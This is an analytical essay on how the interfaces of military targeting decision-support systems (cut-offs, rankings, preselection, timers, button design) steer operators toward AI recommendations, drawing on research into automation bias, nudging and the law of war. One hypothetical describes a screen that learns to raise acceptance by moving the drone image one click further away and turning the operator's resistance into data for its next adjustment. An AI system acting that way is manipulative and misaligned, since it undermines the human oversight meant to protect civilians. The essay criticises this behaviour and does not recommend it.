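# Interface design and the steering of military operators toward AI recommendations

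## Decision-support systems and the people who use them

Armed forces use software to find possible targets in sensor data, rank threats and propose actions. A person usually has to approve the result before anyone acts on it, and that person sees the battlefield largely through a screen. The screen's designers chose which objects it marks, which option appears at the top, what number appears beside that option and which button is easiest to press. Researchers study how far these choices move people toward the machine's recommendation, and whether human approval still serves as the check it is meant to be under military policy and the law of war.

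A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who formally makes the decision. The interface is everything through which that person sees the system's output and responds to it. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) lists physical control panels, dashboards and touchscreens among the parts of an interface.

*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compares military decision-support systems to navigation software, which proposes a route and reports traffic jams while the driver steers. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the military systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees. Software of this kind follows rules that a programmer wrote, so the same input always gives the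 same output. One example is a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems, including the American Maven and the Israeli Gospel and Lavender, use machine learning. Such a system labels an object a missile because it resembles the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. No programmer wrote the rule, and it can be hard for anyone to explain why the system produced a particular output.

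### From sensor data to a proposal

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe, though one product may combine these functions. "This vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle" is a description, "This convoy is heading for the bridge" is a prediction, and "Strike it with long-range artillery" is a prescription. The researchers also warn that the word "support" assumes the software helps, which is an open question in each case.

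The software, which may be several linked programs, turns raw data into a prescription through a series of steps that the ICRC study sets out in an annex. A single vehicle on a road can serve as an example.

1. Fusion combines sources. A radar picks up an unfamiliar shape, and a camera image of the same spot shows whether it is a truck, a person or a tank.
2. Detection and recognition compare the object with known types of target. Some systems work the other way round and flag whatever departs from a baseline of normal activity.
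3. Tracking follows the object as it moves from one sensor's view into another's.
4. Target analysis estimates how much the object matters. With people, this can mean studying phone records: someone who receives far more calls than anyone else in a group may be its leader, or so the inference goes.
5. Planning tools generate courses of action and compare how long each would take, what it would use up and how many lives it would probably cost.
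6. Weapon selection matches the target with an available weapon and models the effects, using such things as blast radius and the construction of nearby buildings.
7. Collateral damage estimation produces a score for the likely harm to civilians. In many armed forces, a score above a set threshold means that the decision must go to a more senior commander.

People used to pass work from one of these steps to the next, so a planner could question an analyst's finding. When one system merges the steps into a single output, the person at the end may be left only to approve or refuse the whole plan, and an early mistake can go unnoticed. If the map puts a clinic in the wrong place, the weapon choice and the damage estimate will both be wrong, however good the later calculations are.

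Speed is a large part of the appeal of decision-support systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes, with the targets already detected.

### The line between decision support and autonomous weapons

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. It also has a narrower role than decision-support systems because it operates during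 a mission, whereas staff use decision-support systems earlier, to draw up target lists, and later, to assess the damage.

For interface design, the most important difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how a mistake leads to harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, while a decision-support system that makes the same mistake harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it. Because that person is the safeguard, Blanchard and Bruun conclude that reducing the risk from decision-support systems has to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what they see.

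The distinction is less firm than the definitions suggest, because the same machine can fit either category. Blanchard and Bruun's example is the American Patriot air-defence system. In manual mode, the software detects and selects an incoming target, and a human operator decides whether to engage. In auto-fire mode, the system engages on its own. Switching between the modes changes a setting but leaves the missiles, the radar and much of the software the same.

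### Who builds the screen and who uses it

In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) distinguish between developers, integrators and users. They were writing about decisions to go to war, but the division fits targeting just as well.

The developer designs or adjusts the system and its screens. This may be a company, a military software unit or an engineer working alongside troops in the field. The integrator fits the system into an organisation's existing networks, procedures and intelligence sources. Integrators tell developers how the product will be used and make sure users understand what the display means. Müller and colleagues hold integrators responsible for making the interface work, and complain that almost everyone forgets them and blames accidents on either a design fault or the user. One company can fill more than one of these roles. Palantir, for instance,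 is both a software vendor and, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Maven's prime software integrator.

People in several roles use these systems. An analyst studies the sensor data and checks what the software has flagged. A targeteer develops targets and matches them with weapons. A commander authorises the attack. "Operator" covers any of these people when they accept or reject a recommendation. The legal adviser, a military lawyer, tells the commander whether a proposed attack would be lawful but does not accept or reject the system's recommendations. Much of the work happens before the commander sees anything. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. A commander may therefore be approving a summary whose contents an analyst accepted on screen earlier.

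These people have very unequal power over the screen, and developers have the most. They choose the layout, the sort order and the score an object must reach before it appears, and they can change any of these in a software update. Updates may come often. Stanley told Defense One that the Pentagon would rather pay for a licence than own the software, and "iterate inside of that license period". Operators may therefore use a different screen in combat from the one they trained on.

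Integrators typically decide which data feeds reach the display and who has permission to see them, though units can have some say as well. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a decision-support system, and that they prepare those forces to adapt the software's settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. In effect, part of the design would then happen in the field, under wartime pressure.

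Operators mostly have to use the system as it is delivered. They can usually zoom, filter and open the underlying image. Some products allow more. Wood and colleagues report Palantir's claim that users of its MetaConstellation platform can write their own rules for alerts and ask it questions in plain English. But an operator who thinks the model draws too many boxes around lorries cannot retrain it during a shift, and can only complain and hope that the complaint reaches a developer. A legal adviser is even further removed from the system, and often depends on the file that the analysts have put together.

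### An example screen

The screen described here is invented, but nothing on it is exotic. Later sections refer back to it.

An artillery brigade is watching a valley where enemy rocket launchers fire and then drive away. The operator is an analyst in the brigade's targeting cell. A map overlaid with drone and satellite images fills most of the display, and yellow boxes mark nine objects the software has detected. A list to the right ranks the nine, and its top row, "Rocket launcher, 87%", is already highlighted. Below the list is a proposal to fire two guided rockets from a named battery, with expected civilian harm given as "low". Under that are a large green Accept button and a smaller grey Reject button. A timer counts down from 90 seconds, the software's estimate of how long the launcher will stay in place.

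The display leaves out much of the information behind the recommendations. The model scored several hundred objects in the valley, but the map shows only those that scored above 60%, a cut-off chosen by a developer. The ranking combines the confidence score with a value that the brigade's staff assigned to each type of vehicle months ago. The 87% is the model's score for the label "rocket launcher". It does not measure whether the strike would be lawful or sensible, and it may not equal the probability that the label is right. The operator can click on the top row to open the drone image, but loading and studying it takes much of the 90 seconds.

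### Who acts, and what silence means

The buttons' functions depend on how the designers divided the work between the operator and the machine. Four arrangements cover most cases. The table applies them to the example screen, assuming that the commander has delegated the authority to fire.

| Arrangement | What happens on the example screen | If the timer runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The software lists the nine objects without preferring any; the operator chooses one and writes the fire order | Nothing happens |
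| Recommendation | The software highlights one object and proposes an action; an operator who agrees still has to write the order | Nothing happens |
| Consent | The software prepares the order and sends it when the operator presses Accept | The proposal lapses |
| Veto | The software sends the order unless the operator presses Reject | The battery receives the order |

Military writers often say that a person is "in the loop" when nothing happens without that person's action (consent), and "on the loop" when the person supervises and can step in (veto). The Patriot's manual mode is close to consent, while its auto-fire mode leaves the operator with a veto at most.

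When a system moves from offering options to asking for consent, the operator goes from composing an order to pressing a button. In both cases, no rocket is launched if the operator does nothing, but under a veto, the strike goes ahead unless the operator stops it. An operator who is distracted, unsure, or still waiting for the drone image to load has then in effect said yes.

On Blanchard and Bruun's account, a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it, as long as it doesn't need the operator's input to function. The bottom row of the table, where the operator has a veto over a weapon, therefore describes an autonomous weapon rather than a decision-support system. Software that forwards a target to the next office or sends a drone for a second look unless someone objects is still supporting a decision that a person has yet to make.

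Real systems combine these arrangements. On the example screen, the strike may require the operator's consent, but the software draws the boxes and sorts the list without asking for approval. Puscas observes that a weapon system that uses machine learning to detect a target but leaves the engagement decision to the operator is not autonomous as such, though it contains functions with varying degrees of autonomy. The operator's consent applies only to the last step, not to the earlier filtering that left several hundred objects without boxes.

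### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability and the other evidence warrant. Blanchard and Bruun quote a slightly different definition, in which people place more confidence in automated outputs than in their own critical deliberation. Taken literally, that definition would count operators as biased even when they defer to a system that is more reliable than their own judgment. Measuring reliance against reliability avoids this problem, and it also means that a high acceptance rate does not prove bias. The ICRC adds that over-reliance is especially likely when the output matches what the user expected.

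Researchers who study automation usually divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when an operator accepts the label "Rocket launcher, 87%" although the drone image shows a lorry loaded with pipes. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a launcher crosses the drone video in plain view but the operator does not report it because no yellow box appears. Checking recommendations more carefully would prevent a strike on the lorry, but it would not help the operator notice the launcher, because the system made no recommendation about it.

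Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice more often than its reliability warrants. An operator who once saw the software mistake a bus for a launcher rejects every launcher it finds for the rest of the week, even though most of them are real. Puscas treats over-trust and under-trust as risks of operating autonomous systems, and expects machine learning to make both worse. A change to the screen that reduces one may increase the other. Making Reject easier to press will help the operator looking at the pipe lorry, but it will also make it easier for the operator who remembers the bus to dismiss a real launcher.

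## What it means to steer an operator through a screen

Steering an operator means arranging the interface so that the operator becomes more likely to choose a particular option. The large green Accept button on the example screen does this, and enlarging the Reject button would too. Steering is not bad in itself, since a fire alarm steers people out of a burning building. Whether a design is objectionable depends on how it changes the choice.

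Suppose again that the software has labelled a lorry full of pipes "Rocket launcher". A developer who puts the drone image beside the label informs the operator, because the image is evidence of whether the vehicle is a launcher or a lorry. Adding the text "Seen leaving a known firing position" is an attempt to persuade, because it offers a reason the operator can check and reject. Displaying 87% when the model's score was 61% would deceive the operator by creating a false belief. Removing the Reject button or punishing everyone who presses it would be coercion.

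The green button adds no evidence or reasons, creates no false belief about the vehicle, and still lets the operator press Reject. If it leads more operators to press Accept, it is what behavioural scientists call a nudge.

### Nudges and hypernudges

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" in a 2008 book. *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?* (Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino, 2023) gives Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that predictably changes what people do while leaving every option open and economic incentives much as they were. Choice architecture is the setting in which a person chooses, including the order of the options, their wording and the effort each one takes.

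The theory grew out of concern for the chooser's own good. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, wanted planners to steer people in "welfare-promoting directions" while leaving them free to choose otherwise. That justification does not carry over to targeting. A diner whom the cafeteria steers towards salad eats the salad, but when a screen steers an operator towards Accept, the people on the road bear the result. The operator's freedom of judgment matters here mostly because it protects those people.

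The condition about incentives also needs adapting, because operators' incentives include time, effort and exposure to blame. If Accept takes one click while Reject opens a form with twelve mandatory fields, both options remain available and nobody's pay has changed, but rejecting takes so much more work that the form is more than a nudge.

The timing of a recommendation can steer an operator even when the advice stays the same. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes software that chooses among three ways of presenting a recommendation. It can show the recommendation immediately, which exploits anchoring, the pull that a first answer exerts on later judgment. It can wait until the person has made an initial decision before showing the recommendation, so that any disagreement prompts careful thought. Or it can ask, after that initial decision,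 whether the person wants to see a recommendation. Based on earlier work on anchoring and automation bias, the researchers expect people to adopt the advice most readily when it comes first, but they have not tested the framework.

Designers can also influence people's beliefs about machines. Pedrazzoli and colleagues suggest that designers can try to trigger automation bias if they want operators to accept a recommendation, or encourage algorithm aversion if they want operators to think critically about it. On the example screen, a "verified by AI" badge might encourage acceptance, while a reminder of last week's mislabelled bus might encourage critical thinking.

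All of these could be fixed and the same for every operator. Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2017) contrasts static nudges, such as salad placed in front of the lasagne, with "hypernudges", which change continuously based on large-scale data analysis. Yeung considers hypernudges extremely powerful. A hypernudging version of the example screen would record which rows an operator opens and how long they hesitate, then rearrange itself in response.

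### Manipulation and deceptive patterns

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Software would meet this definition if it detected when an operator grew careless towards the end of a night shift and held back its weakest recommendations until then.

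The green button is harder to classify, because "covertly" can refer to the feature or to its effect. Everyone can see that the button is green, but few operators will notice that the colour affects them. Some philosophers don't require secrecy, and guilt-tripping is a good reason not to. An operator who reads "Your delay is putting the brigade at risk" under the timer knows what the line is for and may still give in. To cover such cases, manipulation can be defined as influence that works by exploiting a weakness in someone's decision-making, with secrecy usually helpful but not essential.

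A deceptive pattern, also called a dark pattern, is an interface design that misleads, pressures or obstructs users so that they act against their own interests. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, mainly with commercial websites in mind. bidt, a German institute for research on digital transformation, likewise describes dark patterns as design practices that disadvantage users by promoting a behaviour. Familiar examples are a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel, and a "sale ends in ten minutes" clock that restarts when the page reloads.

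Military software could use similar patterns. The twelve-field form behind the Reject button works like the subscription trick. The 90-second timer is deceptive if a developer shortened it to speed up decisions, but not if it shows the software's best estimate of when the launcher will leave. A developer could also relabel the Reject button "Accept risk to own troops". The commercial definition needs one change to fit targeting, because the pattern may harm someone who never sees the screen.

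### Whether any display is neutral

A developer accused of steering can reply that no display is neutral. Screen space and the operator's time are limited, so something must come first and something must be left out. Sunstein (2024) makes the general argument with television channels, which must be numbered. People are more likely to choose channel 2 or 3 than channel 150 or 200, even when switching takes almost no effort. The top row of a target list probably has some similar influence on an operator with 90 seconds to decide.

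A screen may steer an operator more by leaving options out than by ranking one first. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which the commander still sees the alternatives to the recommended target, from the "triage trap", in which the workflow narrows the choice before the commander knows there is one. The software's categories also narrow the choice. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes civilian decisions, such as those on credit and employment, in which a system that defines "merit" or "risk" shapes the options before anyone chooses. The example screen has a label for rocket launchers because a developer created one. If nobody created a label for pipe lorries, the software has to label the lorry as something else or leave it unmarked.

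Every display influences the operator, but not every display steers operators toward a particular choice. If the software shuffled the nine objects for each operator, those who saw the launcher in the top row would be more likely to pick it, but across many operators the order would favour no object. Shuffling would be a poor way to run a targeting cell, because the most urgent object might land in row eight. It is probably most useful in exercises, where comparing shuffled lists with ranked ones would show how much the ranking influences operators' choices.

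Thaler and Sunstein argue against arranging choices at random. In an example quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, a cafeteria director finds that the order of the dishes affects what people eat. She can arrange the food to benefit her customers, at random, or to make them as obese as possible, and it would be odd to recommend either of the last two. The director can choose the beneficial order because she knows that salad is healthier than fries. The developer of a targeting screen doesn't know which of tomorrow's vehicles will be launchers, and if the software could settle that, there would be little need for an operator to check it. Arranging the screen "for the best" therefore can't simply mean arranging it so that operators accept the AI's recommendations.

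The appeal to inevitability can also mislead. An essay in Cato Unbound complains that advocates of nudging regularly present paternalism as unavoidable, which moves the discussion from whether to do it to how. The essay points out that people tend to accept a question as it is put to them, so the advocates are themselves using a framing effect. A vendor shifts the discussion in the same way by answering a complaint about the green button with the claim that all screens influence people. A list needs some order, but a countdown, coloured button or preselected answer is optional, and a developer who adds one should be able to defend it. Sunstein accepts much of this. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture* (2015), he calls it pointless to object to nudging as such but reasonable to object to particular nudges.

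### Four questions about any feature

Four questions help to decide which features are objectionable.

1. Does the feature's effect track how reliable the advice is?
2. Could the operator notice it?
3. Can the operator resist it at reasonable cost?
4. Whose aim does it serve?

A hypothetical example shows why reliability comes first. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With two plain buttons, an operator accepts 70 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. With a large green Accept button, the operator accepts 78 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both screens produce 82 correct decisions, but the green button leads to eight more strikes on launchers and eight more on the wrong object. A sharper drone image might lead the operator to accept 75 of the right ones and only 4 of the wrong ones, for 91 correct decisions, because it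 helps the operator tell good advice from bad, while the green button only makes acceptance more likely.

Whether an operator could notice a feature depends partly on eyesight and partly on knowledge. If the feature would stop working once it was explained to operators in training, it depended on their ignorance. But explaining the feature isn't enough if operators can't tell when the advice itself is bad. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) compares AI systems with MRI scanners. Radiologists can see when a patient fails to hold their breath, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be inaccurate. Most AI systems give no comparable warning, so their users have little to help them judge when to stop relying on the output.

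Resisting a feature's push takes an operator time and effort and may expose them to blame. How much of this burden is reasonable depends on whether the feature pushes toward a strike or away from one. Taking ten extra seconds to confirm a strike on a vehicle that may be a lorry is acceptable in most circumstances, but needing ten extra seconds to stop a strike could make it impossible to stop.

### Whose aim a feature serves

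A targeting screen involves at least four parties whose aims only partly overlap, whereas the consumer literature usually deals with two, a company and its customer. The vendor wants the armed forces to keep paying, which means winning renewals under the licensing arrangement that the Pentagon's Stanley prefers. A high acceptance rate looks good in a sales presentation, whether or not the operators were right to accept. The ministry may want faster targeting with fewer staff, and a record showing that a person approved each strike. The commander wants to destroy the launchers, protect the brigade and stay within the law. The operator wants to make the right call, get through the shift and avoid blame.

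A commander may properly override an operator's own wishes, for example by ordering operators to give launchers priority over supply trucks. But an order has an author, and operators can read it, question it and show it to an investigator afterwards. A commander who wants operators to accept everything that scores above 85% can say so openly in a signed order, but a bright button can have a similar effect without anyone signing for it.

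The developer is not always to blame, either. War on the Rocks calls the triage trap an institutional problem, in which doctrine, commanders' attitudes and how the organisation evaluates staff determine whether people exercise judgment at all. If a unit praises its fastest operators, redesigning the buttons may not change much. The person affected by the decision is a fifth party, and Ji criticises research on human oversight for neglecting them and concentrating on the professional who uses the system. The driver of the pipe lorry has more at stake in the layout than anyone in the brigade but cannot influence it.

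### Four hard cases

A red alarm for a real missile steers the operator forcefully, but it is hard to object to because it is obvious and serves the operator's own aim. Still, the alarm should be judged on its whole record, because its effect doesn't track the danger if it also sounds for flocks of birds every night. The action it prompts matters too. A "Missile approaching" warning draws the operator's attention, while a flashing Engage button pushes the operator to fire at an object that could still be a friendly aircraft.

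Suppose that "Approve" is preselected, so that pressing Enter sends the fire order. The preselection is the same for a score of 61% as for one of 99%, so it fails the first question. The operator can see it and can switch to Reject with one key, which is easy unless only four seconds remain on the clock. A defender of preselection might borrow a rule from Ganapini and colleagues, whose software would push people towards quick acceptance only when the machine is highly confident and has a better record than people on similar tasks. Preselection under those conditions would do better on the first question, provided the confidence and the record are sound. Still, leaving both buttons unselected adds only one keystroke, which seems worthwhile for a decision to fire rockets.

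Good intentions are most plausible when a developer hides low scores to avoid distracting the operator. Nobody could work with several hundred boxes on the map, so leaving out the faintest detections serves the operator's own aim. But the developer might also hide the score of an object that the software recommends. If the top row reads "Rocket launcher" and the operator can't see that the score was 55%, the developer has removed a reason for doubt when doubt was most useful. The operator can't notice or resist either omission. Showing the number of hidden objects, with a button to reveal them, would largely fix the first problem. Fixing the second would require restoring the score or giving some other honest warning that the identification is weak.

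The fourth case is a hypothetical screen that learns which layout makes a particular operator most likely to accept recommendations. If she rejects more of them after opening the drone image, the system might move the image one click further away. The operator with two plain buttons rejected 10 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones. A system rewarded for acceptance could improve only by reversing those 22 rejections, more than half of which were correct. If the operator has any skill at spotting errors, a disproportionate share of the system's gains would come from reversing her correct rejections. She is also unlikely to notice, since she never sees her colleagues' layouts, and the system would use any resistance she develops as data for its next adjustment.

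This is a hypernudge, and it comes very close to manipulation as Susser and colleagues define it. Rewarding the software for correct decisions would remove the worst incentive. But it may take weeks to establish the truth about a strike, if anyone does, while the acceptance rate is available immediately. A developer in a hurry would be tempted to use the acceptance rate instead.

### Does steering require intent?

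In the last example, no engineer decided to move the drone image. Whether such cases count as steering is open to disagreement, because arranging a screen "so that" operators accept a recommendation can describe a purpose or only a result. The literature on nudging is also divided over whether a nudge must be intentional. Sunstein writes that nature and the weather nudge, though neither has intentions. *The Forms and Limits of Choice Architecture as a Tool of Government* (2016) defines a nudge as a technique with which a choice architect intentionally tries to influence someone's behaviour.

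Those who think that only effects matter can argue that the lorry driver is dead whether or not the layout was meant to mislead. Effects are also easier to establish than intent. An exercise can measure how many wrong recommendations operators accept under two layouts, while the purpose behind a button may have to be pieced together from years of meetings, or may never have existed. And a rule against intentional steering would give developers a reason not to investigate how their designs affect operators.

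The argument that a designer's purpose matters starts from the idea that using someone as an instrument is wrong in itself. The operator signs for the decision and thinks it is hers, but someone else has arranged the answer without her knowing. Purpose also helps predict how a developer will change the interface later. *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War*, a doctoral thesis, uses interviews with military practitioners to document attempts to raise users' trust in AI output through confidence scores. A developer who adds a score to help operators judge the output should be pleased when a low score makes them suspicious, but one who wants to raise trust has a reason to treat that suspicion as a fault and change the design to remove it.

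The two views mostly answer different questions. Whether to change a screen should depend on its effects, since a harmless motive doesn't protect someone the software has mistaken for a target. How harshly to judge the people behind the screen should depend partly on what they intended and partly on what they knew. Suppose a developer makes the Accept button green because green is the company colour, and an exercise then shows that operators catch fewer errors. Leaving the button green after that is a choice, even though the original decision was innocent. The same applies to the screen that learns. Nobody chose its layout, but somebody chose to maximise acceptance and could have roughly predicted the result.

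### Woodcock on proportionality

Taylor Kate Woodcock, who researched AI and the law of war at the Asser Institute and the Amsterdam Law School, applies the idea of choice architecture to military legal judgments. The clearest example is the proportionality rule in the law of war, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. In the thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), Woodcock accepts that people may keep the power to decide, but argues that the technology may still "enable and constrain the choice architectures within which decisions are made". Woodcock describes three ways this could alter legal reasoning.

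The first concerns the facts. A commander who sees the valley as nine yellow boxes will think about those nine objects, and perhaps not about the market that opens at noon. The second is that numbers enter standards that are not numerical. "Excessive" has no unit, but the example screen shows expected civilian harm as "low", which is easy to mistake for an answer to the legal question. The third is that legal categories shift as software repeatedly sorts people into "civilian" and "fighter" by statistical resemblance. The University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), an interview with Woodcock, illustrates the danger with a middle-aged man walking down a road, whom AI is more likely to identify as a target than a woman on the same road. Woodcock also recalls a classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from dogs but was actually detecting snow in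 the background.

The law does not necessarily condemn a commander who mistakes a target, provided the decision was reasonable and used the information reasonably available. Woodcock's most worrying point is that if commanders can't foresee when an opaque system will fail, its errors may come to count as reasonable. The system would then influence both the decision and, over time, the standard by which lawyers judge it. Woodcock wants to preserve what she calls "space to hesitate". The speed of AI tends to reduce that space, and a 90-second timer sets a fixed limit on it.

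This legal argument is about what may happen and does not measure how often a display changes commanders' minds. Armed forces estimated civilian harm in numbers before they had machine learning, so AI is not the only cause of quantification. Woodcock acknowledges that mistakes and biases were already part of targeting, but she objects that AI reproduces them systematically and in a form that is hard to contest.

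The first of the four questions also has a limit when applied to proportionality. Investigators can sometimes compare an estimate of "low" civilian harm with the harm the rockets caused. But whether that harm was excessive remains a matter of judgment even when every fact is known, so no accuracy rate can show how far a commander should defer to a machine on that point.

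## Selection, ranking, defaults and time limits

The analyst on the example screen chooses among nine yellow boxes. By then, a cut-off has removed several hundred other objects, a formula has ranked the nine, and a planning tool has filled in a weapon. These design choices influence the operator in different ways.

### Filtering

A lower cut-off misses fewer launchers but marks more objects that aren't launchers. Suppose the software scored 400 objects in the valley, ten of which are launchers. At a cut-off of 60%, the map might show nine boxes, six of them around launchers, leaving four launchers unmarked. At 40%, it might show 40 boxes, nine of them around launchers. That leaves one launcher unmarked, but the operator has 31 wrong boxes to reject, any of which could lead to a strike on the wrong vehicle. The better setting depends on how bad it is to miss a launcher compared with wrongly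 marking a lorry, and the developer makes that judgement when choosing the cut-off.

People mostly judge the options they are shown and seldom ask what is missing, because nothing on the screen prompts them to. They may look again at an incorrect box, but a stretch of road with no box looks the same whether the software found nothing there or found a launcher, scored it at 58%, and did not display it.

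*Making a Combatant* (2026), a conference paper on the version of Maven that Palantir supplies to NATO, argues that risk thresholds, labelling schemes and interface defaults carry assumptions about who may be killed and on what evidence. The 60% cut-off fits this description well, but the paper is about where legal judgments get made and doesn't measure their effects.

### Ranking, and one option or several

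If each drone image takes 30 seconds to load and study, the operator can open three of the nine before the timer runs out. People tend to start at the top of a list and stop at the first option that seems good enough, a habit psychologists call satisficing. The top row therefore gets most of the scrutiny and most of the acceptances, and the operator may never look at a better target in row seven.

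Operators can also wrongly assume that the top row is the most certain identification. Suppose the system ranks vehicles by multiplying the confidence score by the value the staff gave each vehicle type, with launchers worth 10 and command vehicles worth 6. A launcher identified with 62% confidence gets 6.2 points and ranks above a command vehicle identified with 98% confidence, which gets 5.9.

An operator shown a single recommendation decides whether it is acceptable, not which option to choose, and people making that decision tend to look for signs that it is. Showing several options encourages comparison, but weak alternatives can make a poor first choice look strong, and a list of nine objects may lead the operator to assume that at least one deserves a strike, even when none does.

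Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people performed significantly worse when they and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered operators' workload and improved their situation awareness, but performance rose only slightly.

### Preselection and unequal effort

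Operators tend to keep a preselected option out of inertia, and they may also take it as advice because they assume someone competent chose it. Changing it can feel like taking personal responsibility instead of following procedure. Besides the preselected Approve button discussed earlier, the example screen fills in the details of the strike: two guided rockets, a named battery and civilian harm of "low". An analyst who thinks hard about whether the vehicle is a launcher may never ask whether one rocket would be enough.

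When rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, operators who are busy or tired are more likely to accept, and most operators are busy or tired by the end of a shift. Suppose accepting takes two seconds, rejecting takes 45 because the operator must type a reason, and the operator doubts 20 recommendations in a shift. Rejecting all 20 takes 15 minutes, and accepting them takes 40 seconds. The developer may have a good motive for requiring written reasons, since they help engineers find faults, but the requirement still adds work for an operator who has doubts. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, makes the same point about clicks in *The Triage Trap* (2026). Talbert expects approval to become the default if questioning a target takes five clicks and approving it takes one.

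Existing products make it very easy to advance a target through the targeting process. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief demonstrating how to move a detection into Maven's targeting workflow: "left click, right click, left click". Those clicks start the planning and do not launch anything. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of Palantir's platform can run automatically until the only step left for a person is to approve the target, after which the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval through a phone or tablet link.

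The effort needed to find contrary evidence matters just as much. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, recounts that the display did not show how fast the aircraft's altitude was changing, so the controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the rate themselves during combat.

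### Timers and alerts

People short of time usually drop the slowest check first. On the example screen, that means skipping the drone image, which is also the evidence most likely to expose the pipe lorry. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues designed a missile-planning experiment to test the related hypothesis that people under time pressure rely more on automation to cope with the extra work (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*).

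A countdown also shows operators that their chance of hitting the launcher is shrinking, but nothing comparable on the screen shows the harm of hitting a lorry by mistake. Even an honest estimate of when the launcher will leave can mislead operators if they treat zero as the deadline for deciding, because the software may be able to follow the vehicle to its next position.

Very short time limits let operators do little more than react. Cummings reports that Patriot crews in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Confusing and often incorrect displays and a lack of operator training also contributed.

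Each alert interrupts the operator and takes some attention. If the example screen re-sorted its list every ten seconds and chimed each time, an operator halfway through studying one image would have to decide whether to start again. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* describes a test of three rates of replanning in a simulation where people supervised several unmanned vehicles. Rapid replanning could overload the operators and make the whole system perform worse. Operators did badly partly because the system's timing for considering new plans differed from their own. People who hear too many alerts may also start accepting or dismissing them without thinking, probably depending on which button is easier to press.

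### Cummings and the Tomahawk experiment

Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied several of these choices before machine learning reached targeting screens. In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight, and it expected a single strike to involve as many as 128 missiles. If an enemy air-defence launcher appeared, someone would have to decide which missile to divert, a job nobody had done before.

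Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, asked how much of the decision to give the computer. They used a ten-level scale of automation:

- At level 1, the computer gives no help.
- At levels 2 to 4, it offers all the options, a few of them, or one.
- At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it in time.
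- At levels 7 to 9, it acts first, and the levels differ in whether the person finds out.
- At level 10, it ignores the person.

The consent and veto arrangements described for the example screen match levels 5 and 6.

The participants were 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, not naval personnel. After about an hour and a half of training, they worked on paper with a grid that listed missiles down the side and targets across the top. The number in a cell showed how much time remained to redirect that missile to that target. Each student solved one problem with the plain grid and one with an added computer ranking, which marked three candidate missiles with circles shaded from white for a poor fit to black for the best. For half the students, the briefing for the ranked problem included intelligence that the algorithm could not account for and that made its recommendation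 wrong.

Students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < .001), but their overall accuracy did not change significantly (p = .222). More students answered incorrectly when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a sign of automation bias but noted that the test did not establish cause and effect.

Another possible explanation is that the students who saw a wrong recommendation faced a harder problem, because they also had an extra piece of intelligence to work into their answer. A cleaner test would give the same intelligence to students who saw no ranking and compare the two groups.

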